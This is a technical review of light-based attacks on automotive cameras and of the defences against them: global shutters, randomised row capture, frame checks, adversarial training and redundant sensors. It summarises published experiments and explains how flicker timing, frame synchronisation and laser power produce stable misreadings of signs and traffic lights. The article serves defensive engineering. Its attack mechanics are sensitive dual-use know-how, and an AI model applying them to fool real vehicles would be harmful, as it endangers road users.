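# Defending vehicle cameras against light-based attacks: shutters, randomised capture, redundant sensors and adversarial training

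## How light attacks a vehicle camera, and what a defence has to stop

Vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving use cameras to read road signs, traffic lights and lane markings. Radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) help to locate obstacles, but the driving software relies mainly on the camera for the colour of a traffic light or the number on a speed-limit sign. In a light-based attack, someone outside the car shines a lamp, laser or projector at the camera, or at the object in front of it, so that the recognition software receives an image in which the sign is washed out, hidden or altered. Encryption and access controls do not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to break into the vehicle's computers.

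Early demonstrations dazzled the camera. Since 2020, several research groups have shown finer control, using flickering light that looks steady to people but that the camera records as coloured bands across a sign. Engineers can respond by changing the sensor, randomising the way it captures an image, adding filters or extra exposures, checking frames in software, training the recognition model on attacked images, or comparing the camera's output with other sensors and maps. Each response stops only some attacks, and which ones it stops depends on how the image forms.

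### From the lens to the recogniser

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of 77 papers on the security and robustness of camera systems, divides the path of an image into four layers: the physical scene, the sensor, data preparation and the application. Light from the scene passes through the lens and a mosaic of tiny colour filters, so each pixel measures only part of the spectrum. The sensor converts the charge in each pixel into a number. An image signal processor, made up of hardware and software, then turns these numbers into the image that the recognition model receives. It fills in the missing colours, corrects the tone, suppresses noise and scales the picture. Software also uses the finished image to set the exposure and gain of later frames.

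Automatic adjustments like these let attack light damage parts of the image it never reached. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, found that laser light on one part of an image could make the automatic white balance miscolour the rest, and that moving bands could trigger the autofocus and blur the background.

Recognition usually takes two steps. A detector finds the sign and draws a box round it, then a classifier uses only the pixels inside the box to assign a class such as "stop" or "priority road". Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, built a sign reader of this kind to test their attack system, GhostStripe. Traffic-light readers work similarly. In Apollo, the open driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, a map supplies the region of the image where a light should appear, a detector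 boxes the light, and a classifier scores four states: red, yellow, green and black, where black also stands for "uncertain".

If attack light makes the detection step fail, the system misses the sign or signal, though a car with a good map may register that it is missing and slow down. If the system still detects the object but assigns it the wrong class, the driving software receives a wrong result that looks normal.

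### How a rolling shutter turns flicker into bands

Most vehicle cameras use CMOS sensors, the inexpensive image chips also found in phones. Most of these sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads rows one after another, so each row records a slightly different moment. A global shutter instead exposes all rows at once and stores the result until readout. The exposure time is how long a row collects light for one image, and the row readout time is the delay between one row and the next. The exposure time is usually much longer than the row readout time, so the exposures of neighbouring rows overlap.

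An illustrative camera has 1,080 rows, a row readout time of 15 µs (millionths of a second), an exposure time of 0.2 ms and a rate of 30 frames a second, and is pointed at a sign that fills 60 rows. The last row starts collecting light about 16.2 ms after the first, and the whole image takes 16.4 ms, roughly half of the 33.3 ms between the start of one frame and the next. The rows that record the sign collect light during only about 1.1 ms of those 33.3 ms. Light from the attacker's lamp outside those 1.1 ms does not directly affect how the camera records the sign.

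Now suppose the lamp gives one very short flash. It marks every row that is open at that instant. Each row stays open for 0.2 ms and a new one opens every 15 µs, so even the shortest flash marks about 13 neighbouring rows (0.2 ms ÷ 15 µs). In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) worked out that the number of rows a pulse marks is roughly (exposure time + pulse length) ÷ row readout time, give or take one or two depending on where the pulse falls between row starts. Their measurements on a webcam and a surveillance camera matched this rule closely.

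How strongly the light marks each row follows from an image model that Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, set out and that Guo and colleagues later used:

recorded pixel = ambient image + attack-light image × g(v)

The ambient image is what the camera would record without the attack. The attack-light image is what it would record if the attacker's light shone alone, at full strength, for the whole exposure. The factor g(v) is the average of the attack light over the exposure of row v:

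g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt, with t running from v·r to v·r + T

Here T is the exposure time, r is the row readout time, and f(t) is the brightness of the attack light at time t, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The formula applies separately to red, green and blue. If the lamp in the example stays on for 0.05 ms, about ten rows receive the whole pulse and have g = 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25. About three rows on either side receive part of it, and the remaining rows have g = 0, so the attack produces a band with soft edges.

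A steady light gives g = 1 in every row and only brightens the picture. Bands appear only when g differs from row to row, and the exposure time limits how sharply g can change between rows. If the illustrative camera's exposure is lengthened to 4 ms (1/250 of a second), a short flash marks about 267 rows. That is more than four times the height of the sign, so the sign takes on an almost even tint. This is consistent with experiments in which Sayles and colleagues' attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 s, and Guo and colleagues' targeted attack failed at 1/250 s at every distance they tried.

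Guo and colleagues note that a moving camera usually needs an exposure shorter than 1/500 s to avoid motion blur, so long exposures are not a practical defence. At night the camera lengthens its exposure anyway, and Köhler and colleagues point out that this makes fine bands impossible.

Attack light only adds to the scene light a pixel records, up to the pixel's maximum value. Yan and colleagues capped the sum of the two at this maximum in their simulations. When the sum exceeds the maximum, the pixel holds no information about the scene, so any software repair is a guess.

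The attack-light image also depends on the route the light takes. A lamp shining on the sign produces an image containing the sign's shapes and colours, while a laser aimed into the lens produces glare unrelated to the scene.

### What each attack exploits, and what it requires

A blinding attack exploits the ceiling just described by shining enough light into the camera to saturate much or all of the image. Even a single-colour laser can do this, because at high power some of its light leaks through the filters for the other colours. The attacker needs a line of sight to the lens and enough power, but doesn't need to time the attack or know anything about the camera or the model.

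Blinding attacks are easy to detect. Köhler and colleagues compared consecutive video frames using a standard measure of image similarity and set the alarm threshold so that normal driving never triggered it. In one such comparison, the threshold caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the attacks that put bands across the image.

Those bands are characteristic of a stripe attack, which uses flickering light that a rolling shutter records as bands across the image. An attacker can send the light into the lens, as Köhler and colleagues and Yan and colleagues did with a laser, but this requires a line of sight and, against a moving car, continuous aim at a very small target. An attacker can also light an object such as a sign, as Sayles and colleagues and Guo and colleagues did, which removes the aiming problem but requires outshining the daylight on it.

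Attacks with more specific effects require more precise timing and more knowledge of the system. Projecting bands at random heights requires no synchronisation. Holding the bands still requires knowing the camera's frame rate, which manufacturers usually publish, and placing them at a chosen height requires knowing when each frame begins. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer also needs a copy of the recognition model, or at least the ability to query one.

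Cameras with temporal HDR take several exposures in sequence and merge them into one image. Pulsed light can exploit this by hitting some exposures and missing others, so the attacker needs a line of sight and must time the pulses. Infrared attacks work because image sensors can detect light that people cannot see. They require a line of sight to the lens or the sign, and a camera without an effective infrared filter.

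Projected patterns exploit no flaw in the sensor. A projector throws a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, or a pattern onto a sign, and the camera records faithfully what is there. The attacker needs a view of the surface rather than of the lens, needs no timing, and needs the model only to optimise the pattern against it. People nearby can see the projection, which is its main drawback. (A projector aimed into the lens is a separate case, since it creates ghost images through reflections inside the optics.)

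Kühr and colleagues graded published attacks from 1 to 5 under ISO 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard, by combining the harm an attack could do with the ease of carrying it out. Both attacks that projected images onto the scene scored 5, as did one that blinded the camera with infrared. A blinding attack that takes only standard equipment and little skill scored 4. The seven rolling-shutter attacks in the review scored between 2 and 4. The reviewers judged these 2024 grades from the papers, not from field tests. A manufacturer that protected its cameras only against rolling-shutter attacks would not have addressed the attacks with the highest grades.

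Light can mislead lidar and stereo depth measurement too, which becomes important once those sensors serve as a check on the camera.

### What the stripe-attack experiments found

Sayles and colleagues lit objects with flickering LEDs and photographed them with a phone. They had full access to the model under attack, ResNet-101, a classifier trained on everyday objects from the ImageNet collection, and they optimised the flicker to work wherever the bands fell in the image. Their headline result came from a physical test with a coffee mug, which the classifier labelled "perfume" in 84% of 167 images taken from varying angles at an exposure of 1/2000 s. At 1/750 s the rate was 72%. They could not choose the label freely, because translucent bands push an image towards some classes and not others. The test used a mug and an everyday-object classifier, so its results cannot be used to estimate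 the success rate against road signs in front of a moving car. Sayles and colleagues expected the attack to suit dim or indoor settings.

Köhler and colleagues had the broader and cruder aim of making objects disappear. They produced bands on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, and none on the one global-shutter camera. To measure the effect on recognition, they recorded bands with a surveillance camera in near darkness and overlaid them on frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos. This produced about 7 million corrupted frames. They counted an object as hidden when no box in the attacked image matched its original box closely enough.

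Köhler and colleagues report in their headline result that the attack hid up to 75% of objects from SSD, a fast detector. Their detailed results show up to 90% for SSD and 65% for the slower Faster R-CNN at the strongest settings. They acknowledge that overlaying leaves out some of the camera's reactions, such as automatic exposure and focus. Frames from a real attack could therefore look different.

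Longer exposures strengthened this attack, which seems to contradict Sayles and colleagues' results, probably because the two studies used different exposure ranges. Köhler and colleagues overlaid bands recorded at exposures between 0.032 and 0.2 ms, all shorter than any Sayles and colleagues tried. Within that range, a longer exposure mainly lets in more laser light. Hiding an object also requires only disrupting the image, not the fairly exact pattern needed to produce a chosen wrong label.

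Köhler and colleagues then tested the attack on a simulated self-driving car, overlaying the bands on frames from its wide-angle camera and leaving its other sensors alone. When a pedestrian crossed the road, collisions rose from 5% of runs to 67% with SSD and 47% with Faster R-CNN. When a cyclist crossed, they rose from 15% to 65% with SSD and from 0% to 97% with Faster R-CNN. The detector that lost fewer objects in the frame-by-frame test did worse in one of the two driving scenarios, so it is risky to choose a defence on frame-level scores alone.

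Yan and colleagues attacked traffic-light recognition by placing a single coloured band over the signal in the camera image, adding green to a red light or red to a green one. Their stationary tests used five cameras, two open-source recognisers and up to 120 placements of an experimental traffic light for each colour. The maximum success rates given in their abstract, 30% for red-to-green and 86.25% for green-to-red, both came from the most vulnerable camera, whose sensor they believe Tesla used. The averages across all five cameras were 20.53% and 44.95%. In another 34.59% of red-to-green attempts and 26.76% of green-to-red attempts, the recogniser found no traffic light.

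They also tested a moving car at up to 20 km/h. With the laser inside the vehicle, which removes the problem of aiming, the attack changed the colour over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials, for more than a second in the best cases. With an attacker at the roadside, 40 to 80 m away and aiming by hand, it turned red to green in 16 of 38 trials and green to red in 9 of 50. Red to green, the more dangerous error, was therefore the more common one here, although it was rarer in the stationary tests. With so few trials the margin of error is wide, but the stationary averages are clearly not an upper limit on how often the attack can succeed.

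GhostStripe extended the stripe attack to road signs. The lamp stands near the sign and looks like ordinary lighting to people. Guo and colleagues drove a car towards a stop sign in daytime at about 10 km/h, using the camera that Baidu specifies for Apollo. They passed the frames to a detector and a small classifier trained on 43 classes of German road sign.

The untargeted version of GhostStripe keeps the bands steady but does not control their height, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong class results. When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, this version caused a wrong class in 81.5% of frames on average, and in the best run the classifier gave the same wrong class in 94% of frames. The targeted version needs a device on the victim's car to sense the start of each frame. An attacker might install this device during maintenance. The targeted version changed "stop" to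 "priority road" in 83.2% of frames on average and 97% in the best run.

On the stop sign, the attack worked almost as well when the attackers could only query the classifier and didn't know its internals, with average success rates of 73.4% and 82.4%. It was less effective on the "yield" sign, possibly because of the sign's distinctive triangular shape. In a stationary test, the untargeted attack succeeded in 54.8% of frames when the attackers had full knowledge of the classifier, and in none when they could only query it.

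These percentages can't be compared directly because each study counted something different. Sayles and colleagues counted photographs with a chosen label, Köhler and colleagues counted lost objects, Yan and colleagues counted placements of a traffic light, and Guo and colleagues counted video frames. All four also measured success only against recognisers designed in 2020 or earlier. A newer model may classify a striped sign correctly more often, but the image will still be striped because the bands form in the sensor.

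### Why an error that persists is worse than an error in one frame

A car bases its decisions on several frames. Apollo, for instance, weighs traffic-light results over a 1.5-second window, which holds 45 frames at 30 frames a second. If the recogniser reads a stop sign correctly in most frames and as various other signs in the rest, a majority vote gives the right answer, and the inconsistent readings are evidence of a fault. But if it reads the sign as "priority road" in nearly all of them, the vote gives the wrong answer, with little disagreement between frames to reveal the error. Guo and colleagues call an attack stable when it produces the same wrong result over enough consecutive frames.

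The GhostStripe team's comparison with a simpler attack shows the effect of stability. They used the bands from their untargeted attack but didn't control the timing, much as Sayles and colleagues had done. This produced a wrong class in 54.5% of frames, but the most frequent wrong class accounted for only 22.4%, while the correct class still accounted for 45.5%. On these averages, a vote across frames would return "stop". With timing control, the correct class appeared in only 18.5% of frames and one wrong class in about half, so the vote would return that wrong class.

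Keeping the bands stable is also the hardest part for the attacker. The flicker has to repeat at exactly the camera's frame rate. On the illustrative camera, a 1% mismatch shifts the bands by about 22 rows each frame, so they slide across the whole sign in three frames. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches, and the attacker has to adjust the flicker to follow it. When Guo and colleagues switched off that tracking in the targeted version of the attack, the share of frames classified as the attacker's chosen class fell from 83.2% to 35.3%.

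A defence can therefore be useful without cleaning up every frame. If it makes the bands unsteady, the car gets noisy readings that software can treat as a malfunction, rather than consistent false ones. But if the car brakes or hands over control whenever its readings turn noisy, an attacker can easily stop it.

It is also unclear how long an error has to last to affect how a car drives. Yan and colleagues replayed their best results in a driving simulator, and Apollo's car began to brake or move less than half a second after the recognised colour changed, or fewer than 15 frames at 30 frames a second. Guo and colleagues could not run the equivalent test for signs because they knew of no publicly available driving software that acts on signs it reads on the road.

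### Which defences could address which attacks

The table rates each defence against each attack. "Yes" means that the defence could remove the mechanism behind the attack or reliably expose the attack, "partly" means that it could weaken the attack or work in some cases, and "no" means that it leaves the attack largely unaffected. The ratings are based on how the attacks and defences work, not on test results. Kühr and colleagues made a similar matrix in the same way and also left most of its links untested. Other sensors are rarely rated "yes" because lidar and radar cannot read the colour of a traffic signal, and a map cannot provide its current state.

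| Attack | Global shutter | Randomised capture | Infrared filter or different HDR exposures | Detecting and repairing frames | Adversarial training (on attacked images with correct labels) | Other sensors and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | No | No | Partly: extra exposures may keep detail near the glare | Partly: detection yes, repair no | No | Partly |
| Stripe attack into the lens | Partly: the bands go, the glare stays | Partly: the bands scatter or move, the light stays | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
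| Stripe attack on the sign | Yes, apart from an even tint | Partly: the bands scatter or move | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Pulsed light against temporal HDR | No | Partly | Yes, if the exposures coincide | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Infrared light | No | No | Yes, if the filter blocks the wavelength | Partly | Partly | Partly: other cameras may share the weakness |
| Projected patterns | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes for false obstacles, partly for altered signs |

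## Replacing the rolling shutter with a global shutter

A global shutter removes the bands that a stripe attack produces, and Köhler et al. and Guo et al. both put it first among the hardware countermeasures they discuss. However, the attacker's light still reaches the sensor, and the change would reduce image quality and cost carmakers money.

### How a global-shutter pixel works

Every pixel contains a photodiode, which converts light into electrons. A sensor commonly has one analogue-to-digital converter per column of pixels to turn those electrons into numbers, so it can read only one row at a time. A rolling shutter staggers the exposures so that each row finishes collecting light just as the converters become free to read it. A global shutter instead uses a small memory in every pixel to hold the signal until the converters can read it.

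Axis' *Global shutter vs rolling shutter* (2026), a guide from a security camera maker, describes how a global shutter captures an image. All the photodiodes start collecting light at the same time. The exposure ends when all the pixels simultaneously transfer their signals into their memories. The converters then read the memories row by row, and light that falls on the photodiodes during this readout does not count towards that image.

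Pixel memory is either charge-domain, which stores the electrons themselves, or voltage-domain, which converts them into a voltage and holds it on a capacitor. The choice affects how much noise the pixel adds and how well it keeps out stray light.

If the example camera (1,080 rows, a 0.2 ms exposure, 15 µs per row, 30 frames a second) had a global shutter, all its rows would collect light during the same 0.2 ms. The sensor would then take 16.2 ms to read the stored values and wait for the next frame, which would start 33.3 ms after the first.

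### What the attacker's light can still do

With a global shutter every row is open at the same time, so the row number v drops out of the factor g(v) in the image model. If P is the time between frames, then in frame number n every row has the same factor:

G(n) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt, with t running from n·P to n·P + T

recorded pixel = ambient image + attack-light image × G(n)

With a global shutter, each frame has one value of G for each of red, green and blue. The attacker can control only these three numbers by changing the timing of the light, so the whole sign gets a single colour. With a rolling shutter, the rows that record the sign collect light over about 1.1 ms, a little more than five exposures of 0.2 ms, so an attacker has room for roughly five bands on the sign, each in its own colour.

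The 0.05 ms flash gave about ten rows of the rolling-shutter image a g of 0.25. With a global shutter, it gives all 1,080 rows G = 0.25 if it falls inside the exposure, and doesn't appear in the image if it falls outside. A flash at a random moment has only a 0.75% chance of overlapping the exposure at all (0.25 ms ÷ 33.3 ms). Axis illustrates the same behaviour with the infrared flashes of traffic cameras, which light the full picture on a global-shutter sensor and leave a bright band on a rolling-shutter one.

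An attacker who cannot time single flashes would use a steady light or a fast flicker. With a lamp that is on for 0.2 ms and off for 0.2 ms, g on the rolling-shutter camera rises and falls about once every 27 rows, which puts about two bright bands across the sign. On the global-shutter camera the bands disappear, but each exposure starts at a different point in the lamp's cycle from the one before. The gap between frames contains 83⅓ cycles, so if the lamp is fully on during the first exposure, G runs 1, 0.33, 0.33 and then repeats. The lit area is therefore brighter in every third frame, which could also disturb the automatic exposure. To avoid this, the attacker has to match the flicker to a multiple of the frame rate or leave the lamp on.

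How much harm an even tint can do depends on what the camera is reading. Köhler and colleagues argue, without having measured it, that a colour tint has little effect on object detectors because detectors rely mainly on edges and fine detail. The nearest experiment is Guo and colleagues' test at 1/250 s, an exposure long enough to merge most of the bands. Their targeted attack failed, but the classifier still often misclassified the sign at short range. Some banding probably survived there because a nearby sign fills more rows, so the test does not show what an even tint alone would do.

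Traffic lights are a harder case because their colour conveys their meaning. Yan and colleagues demonstrated an attack that laid a band of green laser light across a red signal. A global shutter would spread that green over every row the glare reaches, including the signal, and the recogniser might still report green. The driver or a software check would be more likely to notice that the picture looked wrong, but nothing in the image model guarantees a correct reading.

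A global shutter also helps an attacker who knows exactly when each exposure begins. The illustrative camera collects light for only 0.6% of the time, so a lamp that flashed only during exposures could be far brighter for the same average power. Axis recommends this technique for a camera's own lamp, and calculates that the lamp of a traffic camera with a 1 ms exposure at 25 frames a second could ideally be 40 times as bright at its peak. The attacker would need to synchronise the lamp with the camera, and Guo and colleagues had to fit a device to the victim's car to achieve that kind of synchronisation.

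### Would the remaining attack be easier to notice?

Köhler and colleagues write that a global shutter reduces a stripe attack to simple blinding. They also measured how much easier blinding is to detect, and this measurement is the best available evidence that a global shutter would help even though the light still enters the camera.

They took ten pairs of consecutive frames from each of 100 driving videos and overlaid either bands or a blinding pattern on the second frame of each pair. They then scored how much the two frames differed, using three standard measures of image similarity (SSIM, MS-SSIM and UQI). A low alarm threshold catches more attacks but also sets off more false alarms.

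To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot, for every possible threshold, the share of attacks caught against the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm. The area under this curve, called the ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen normal pair. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

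For blinding, the three measures scored 0.99, 1.0 and 1.0. For stripe attacks, they scored 0.61, 0.68 and 0.80 in one setting, and 0.67, 0.79 and 0.81 in another with a longer exposure and shorter pulses. Longer pulses made the bands easier to detect.

Even these middling scores overstate the detector's performance, because they include thresholds that no carmaker could use. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a false alarm about every three seconds. With no false alarms allowed, the worst combination of setting and measure detected 6.55% of stripe attacks but every blinding attack.

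The comparison did not include a global-shutter camera. Its blinding patterns were overlaid on existing video to represent a light that overwhelms the picture. A stripe attack on a global-shutter camera might have a much weaker effect, such as the G of 0.25 in the example above, and nobody has measured where such an image would score between "normal" and "blinded". The method also compares each frame with the one before it, so it can catch a light that switches on suddenly or flickers, but it may miss one that brightens slowly and then stays on, because little changes from one frame to the next.

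Light aimed at a sign is even harder to detect this way. A sign covering 60 by 60 pixels of a 1,080 by 1,920 image makes up 0.17% of the picture, so a change in its colour barely affects a measure taken over the whole frame. The claim that a global shutter makes the attack obvious is therefore plausible for a strong laser aimed into the lens, but it does not extend to a lamp that lights only the sign. Against such a lamp, the defence has to work by weakening the attack, and the evidence that it does so is the image model and the long-exposure test.

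### What the extra memory costs

The memory takes up room that the photodiode could otherwise use. According to *Towards High-Frequency Tracking and Fast Edge-Aware Optimization* (2023), this reduces the light gathered, raises the cost and limits how densely the pixels can be packed. *C-BLUE One* (2022), a paper on cameras for astronomy, notes that the memory also needs a metal shield against light, so the light-sensitive part can never fill the whole pixel. Tiny lenses over the pixels recover some of the lost light.

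According to Sekine, Kobayashi and colleagues (2017), in *Development of Gentle Slope Light Guide Structure*, global shutters reduced performance most in small pixels. Manufacturers can now stack two chips and move the pixels' storage to the lower one, and global-shutter sensors for car cabins have pixels 2.1 to 2.2 µm (thousandths of a millimetre) across. Road-facing rolling-shutter sensors use 2.1 µm pixels, so pixel size alone no longer rules out a global shutter.

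Noise remains a disadvantage of global shutters. Resetting a storage node leaves a small random charge. Charge-domain pixels can measure the level just after the reset and subtract it from the signal. Voltage-domain pixels tend to be noisier, and Axis notes that turning up the gain helps little because the noise enters before the amplifier. A 12-megapixel global-shutter sensor that OMNIVISION announced in October 2026 for factories and roadside systems has a read noise of 2.8 electrons. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, Sony reported 0.96 electrons for a cabin sensor with much smaller pixels, apparently in its rolling-shutter colour mode. Larger pixels and a brighter lens can compensate, but they cost more.

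For a road-facing camera, dynamic range matters more. It is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that the sensor can record in one image, and a camera facing a low sun or the end of a tunnel needs a lot of it. Engineers give it in decibels, where each 20 dB is a factor of ten:

- OMNIVISION's new global-shutter sensor reaches 74 dB, or about 5,000 to 1.
- *A 1000 fps High-Dynamic-Range Global Shutter CMOS Image Sensor*, published in 2025, reports 95 dB, but with pixels 24 µm wide, which have about 130 times the area of a 2.1 µm pixel.
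- Sony's IMX775 cabin sensor reaches 110 dB, or about 316,000 to 1, in colour. Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2025) uses a rolling shutter for those colour images and keeps the global shutter for near-infrared ones.
- A road-facing rolling-shutter sensor that the chipmaker onsemi presented in 2022 reaches 150 dB by combining two exposures.

These figures come from sensors built for different jobs, so they overstate the effect of the shutter alone. Sony's symposium data allow a closer comparison because one chip works in both modes. A pixel holds 13,000 electrons in rolling-shutter colour mode and 5,000 in global-shutter infrared mode. The two modes record different light, so this comparison doesn't isolate the shutter's effect either. Still, a pixel with less capacity fills up sooner, so a carmaker that switched to a global shutter to stop stripe attacks could end up with a camera that is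 easier to blind.

The memory can also pick up light before readout. Designers measure this as parasitic light sensitivity, the memory's response to light relative to the photodiode's. Mizuno, Tsutsui and colleagues (2020), in *A High-Performance 2.5 μm Charge Domain Global Shutter Pixel*, report a photodiode 10,400 times as sensitive as the memory. On the illustrative camera, the bottom row is read out about 16.2 ms after a 0.2 ms exposure ends, a delay 81 times as long as the exposure. In steady light, its memory picks up an extra 0.8% of the signal (81 ÷ 10,400), while the top row's picks up almost nothing.

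This means flickering light can still affect the image slightly. A flash during readout brightens only the rows that haven't been read yet, leaving a step in brightness partway down the picture. The step would be invisible with an ordinary lamp, but a laser strong enough to deliver 100 times a pixel's maximum in one exposure could raise the bottom row by 78% of that maximum if it stayed on throughout the readout.

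Better isolation sharply reduces the effect. OMNIVISION's October sensor has a shutter efficiency of 106 dB, or about 200,000 to 1, which cuts the 78% to 4%. *A Stacked Back Side-Illuminated Voltage Domain Global Shutter CMOS Image Sensor* (2020) describes a design with leakage below −140 dB, or one part in ten million. *Charge-Domain Type 2.2 µm BSI Global Shutter Pixel with Dual-Depth DTI* (Yokoyama, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller pixel that uses thicker silicon and deep trenches to keep light away from the memory. The laser example is calculated from published ratios, and this kind of attack is untested. Still, a carmaker buying a global-shutter sensor for security should ask for the leakage figure.

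Axis says that global-shutter sensors are more expensive because their pixels are more complex, and Köhler and colleagues warn that costs rise dramatically when a manufacturer has to retrofit existing systems. Neither source gives a figure. A retrofit would probably also require retuning the image processing and revalidating the recognition model, since both were built for the old camera's images.

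### Why road-facing cameras keep the rolling shutter

At a trade conference in Brussels in September 2022, the sensor maker Onsemi said that its rolling-shutter sensors deliver up to about 60 frames a second, enough for current driving, without the complexity and cost of a global shutter. Samsung agreed that a rolling shutter is sufficient for driver assistance, but said that cameras watching the driver need a global one. Shukri reported both companies' statements in *Image Sensors Technology* for the analysis firm TechInsights.

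Buyers usually choose a global shutter because a rolling shutter distorts fast-moving objects, but this distortion is small when the camera looks along a road. Axis calculates that if a camera above the road films cars 30 m away, the image of a car travelling at 100 km/h stretches or shrinks by about 3 pixels, or 0.5%. A car crossing the view at the same speed would appear to lean by 11 degrees, but a front camera mostly looks along the road. Carmakers would therefore lose dynamic range for little everyday benefit, and resistance to stripe attacks would have to be the main reason to switch.

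Suppliers of road-facing sensors compete on features other than the shutter. In September 2026 OMNIVISION announced an 8-megapixel exterior sensor, the OX08D30, and promoted its dynamic range and its handling of LED traffic lights, which flicker and can look dark in a short exposure. A global shutter does not prevent this. In an earlier interview with the conference organiser AutoSens, the company said it also considered higher frame rates, size and power consumption in its 8-megapixel designs.

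The trade-off is different inside the cabin, where the camera has to follow eye movements and blinks, often in the dark. A global shutter lets it use short, synchronised infrared flashes. Demand for these cameras is growing because the European Union now requires all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reported that the rule took effect in July.

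Automotive sensors announced or shown in 2025 and 2026 reflect this split. OMNIVISION (2025) billed its OX05C as the industry's first global-shutter sensor with high dynamic range for cabins, though its announcement gives no figure for that range. EEDesignIt's *OMNIVISION’s Latest Sensor Raises the Bar for In-Cabin Vision Systems* describes a smaller model, also for cabins. SmartSens (2026) showed sensors for the front, the surroundings and the cabin, but described only the driver-monitoring one as global shutter.

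| Sensor | Position | Shutter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIVISION OX05C, 5 megapixels | Cabin | Global | Samples in October 2025, mass production due in 2026 |
| OMNIVISION OX01N1B, 1.5 megapixels | Cabin | Global | Announced in 2025 |
| Sony IMX775, 5 megapixels | Cabin | Global for near-infrared, rolling for colour | Mass production planned for spring 2026 |
| SmartSens SC233AT, 2.3 megapixels | Cabin (driver monitoring) | Global | Shown in June 2026 |
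| SmartSens SC860AT, 8.3 megapixels | Front | Not stated | Shown in June 2026 |
| OMNIVISION OX08D30, 8 megapixels | Exterior | Not stated | In mass production in September 2026 |

STMicroelectronics also lists a 2.7-megapixel automotive sensor that can work in either shutter mode and records both colour and near-infrared. None of these companies advertises a global-shutter sensor for a road-facing camera. Custom or older designs may exist, but a carmaker could not choose such a sensor from the current ranges in the table.

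### What a global shutter leaves open

A cabin sensor moved to the windscreen would need a filter in front of it to block infrared, just as a rolling-shutter camera does. Cabin sensors are deliberately sensitive to infrared so that they can image the driver at night, and the colour pixels in Sony's design respond to it too. Sony's chip estimates the infrared part of the signal and subtracts it, but if an attacker's infrared lamp saturates the pixel, subtraction can't recover the correct value.

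A global shutter does not remove projected patterns. G describes only how the light varies over time, while a projected pedestrian or a pattern on a sign is part of the attack-light image. If the projector stays on, G = 1 in every frame and the camera records the whole projected image. A global shutter does not prevent blinding either, because a steady beam has as long to saturate the image as it does with a rolling shutter.

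Little experimental evidence supports this defence. Köhler and colleagues tested only one global-shutter camera, an industrial model pointed at a printed picture of a busy intersection. It had a CCD sensor, an older technology that moves charge across the chip to read it. The global-shutter sensors now sold for cars are CMOS chips with a memory in each pixel, which have their own capacity limits and leakage. Guo and colleagues attacked only a rolling-shutter vehicle camera and suggested the global shutter without testing it. Neither study measured how often a recogniser misreads a sign or a traffic light through an automotive global-shutter camera under attack, and no other published study appears to have done so.

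## Randomising the scan order and the timing of capture

A carmaker that keeps the rolling shutter can still make it harder to exploit. A stripe attack relies on the sensor exposing its rows from top to bottom on a regular schedule. If the sensor exposes its rows in an order the attacker cannot predict, and the camera then sorts them back into place, a band of light becomes single lines scattered over the image. Simpler versions keep the top-to-bottom order but vary which row comes first, when each frame starts or how long each row collects light. The attack studies that propose random row orders, starting rows and frame timing did not measure how often a recogniser still fails when the camera uses them.

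### How a random scan order works

The idea comes from photography research that did not address security. Gu, Hitomi and colleagues (2010), in *Coded Rolling Shutter Photography*, proposed a sensor that controls the readout time and exposure length of each row, to photograph fast motion and capture a high dynamic range in a single shot. They argued that this needs new control logic on the chip but no new pixels. Vera and colleagues (2022), in *Shuffled Rolling Shutter for Snapshot Temporal Imaging*, used a shuffled exposure order to recover several video frames from one captured image.

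An ordinary rolling shutter starts exposing row v at time v·r, where r is the row readout time. With a random order, the sensor assigns each row a slot s(v), and no two rows share a slot. On the illustrative camera from the earlier sections (1,080 rows, 15 µs per row, a 0.2 ms exposure, 30 frames a second), the slots run from 0 to 1,079. The share of the attack light that reaches row v becomes:

g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt, with t running from s(v)·r to s(v)·r + T

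The sensor still reads one row every 15 µs, so capturing a frame takes no longer than before. The camera has to send the list of slots with each frame, which adds about 1.5 kB for 1,080 rows. The image signal processor has to store the whole frame before it can fill in the missing colours, because it needs neighbouring rows, which no longer arrive one after the other. Recognition waits for the complete image in either case, so the extra delay is roughly the time the processor needs for one pass over the image.

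The scan order has to change with every frame. If the sensor kept using the same secret order, a lamp flickering at the frame rate would light the same scattered lines each time, and the recogniser could give the same wrong answer frame after frame.

### What happens to the attacker's light

Scanning the rows in random order removes the benefit of timing a flash well. On the illustrative camera, even the shortest flash marks 13 consecutive slots. With an ordinary scan, an attacker with good timing can place all 13 marked rows on a sign that fills 60 rows. With a random order, the flash marks an average of 13 × 60 ÷ 1,080, or about 0.7, rows of the sign, and it misses the sign completely in 47% of frames. An untimed flash during an ordinary scan also marks 0.7 rows of the sign on average, usually none and occasionally 13.

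Randomising the scan order does not remove the light. If the lamp is on for half the time, each row has a 50% chance of being lit, so about 30 of the sign's 60 rows are lit in each frame, usually between 23 and 37. On average, this adds as much light to the sign as an even tint at half strength. The attacker can still choose the colour and strength of that tint without synchronisation, but can no longer choose which part of the sign gets which colour.

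The lines can also spread when the camera fills in missing colours. In one of the two methods that Yan and colleagues modelled, each missing colour value is an average of neighbouring pixels, including those in the rows above and below. One lit row can therefore change the colours in three rows. If half the rows are lit at random, only about one row in eight is unlit and has unlit rows on both sides.

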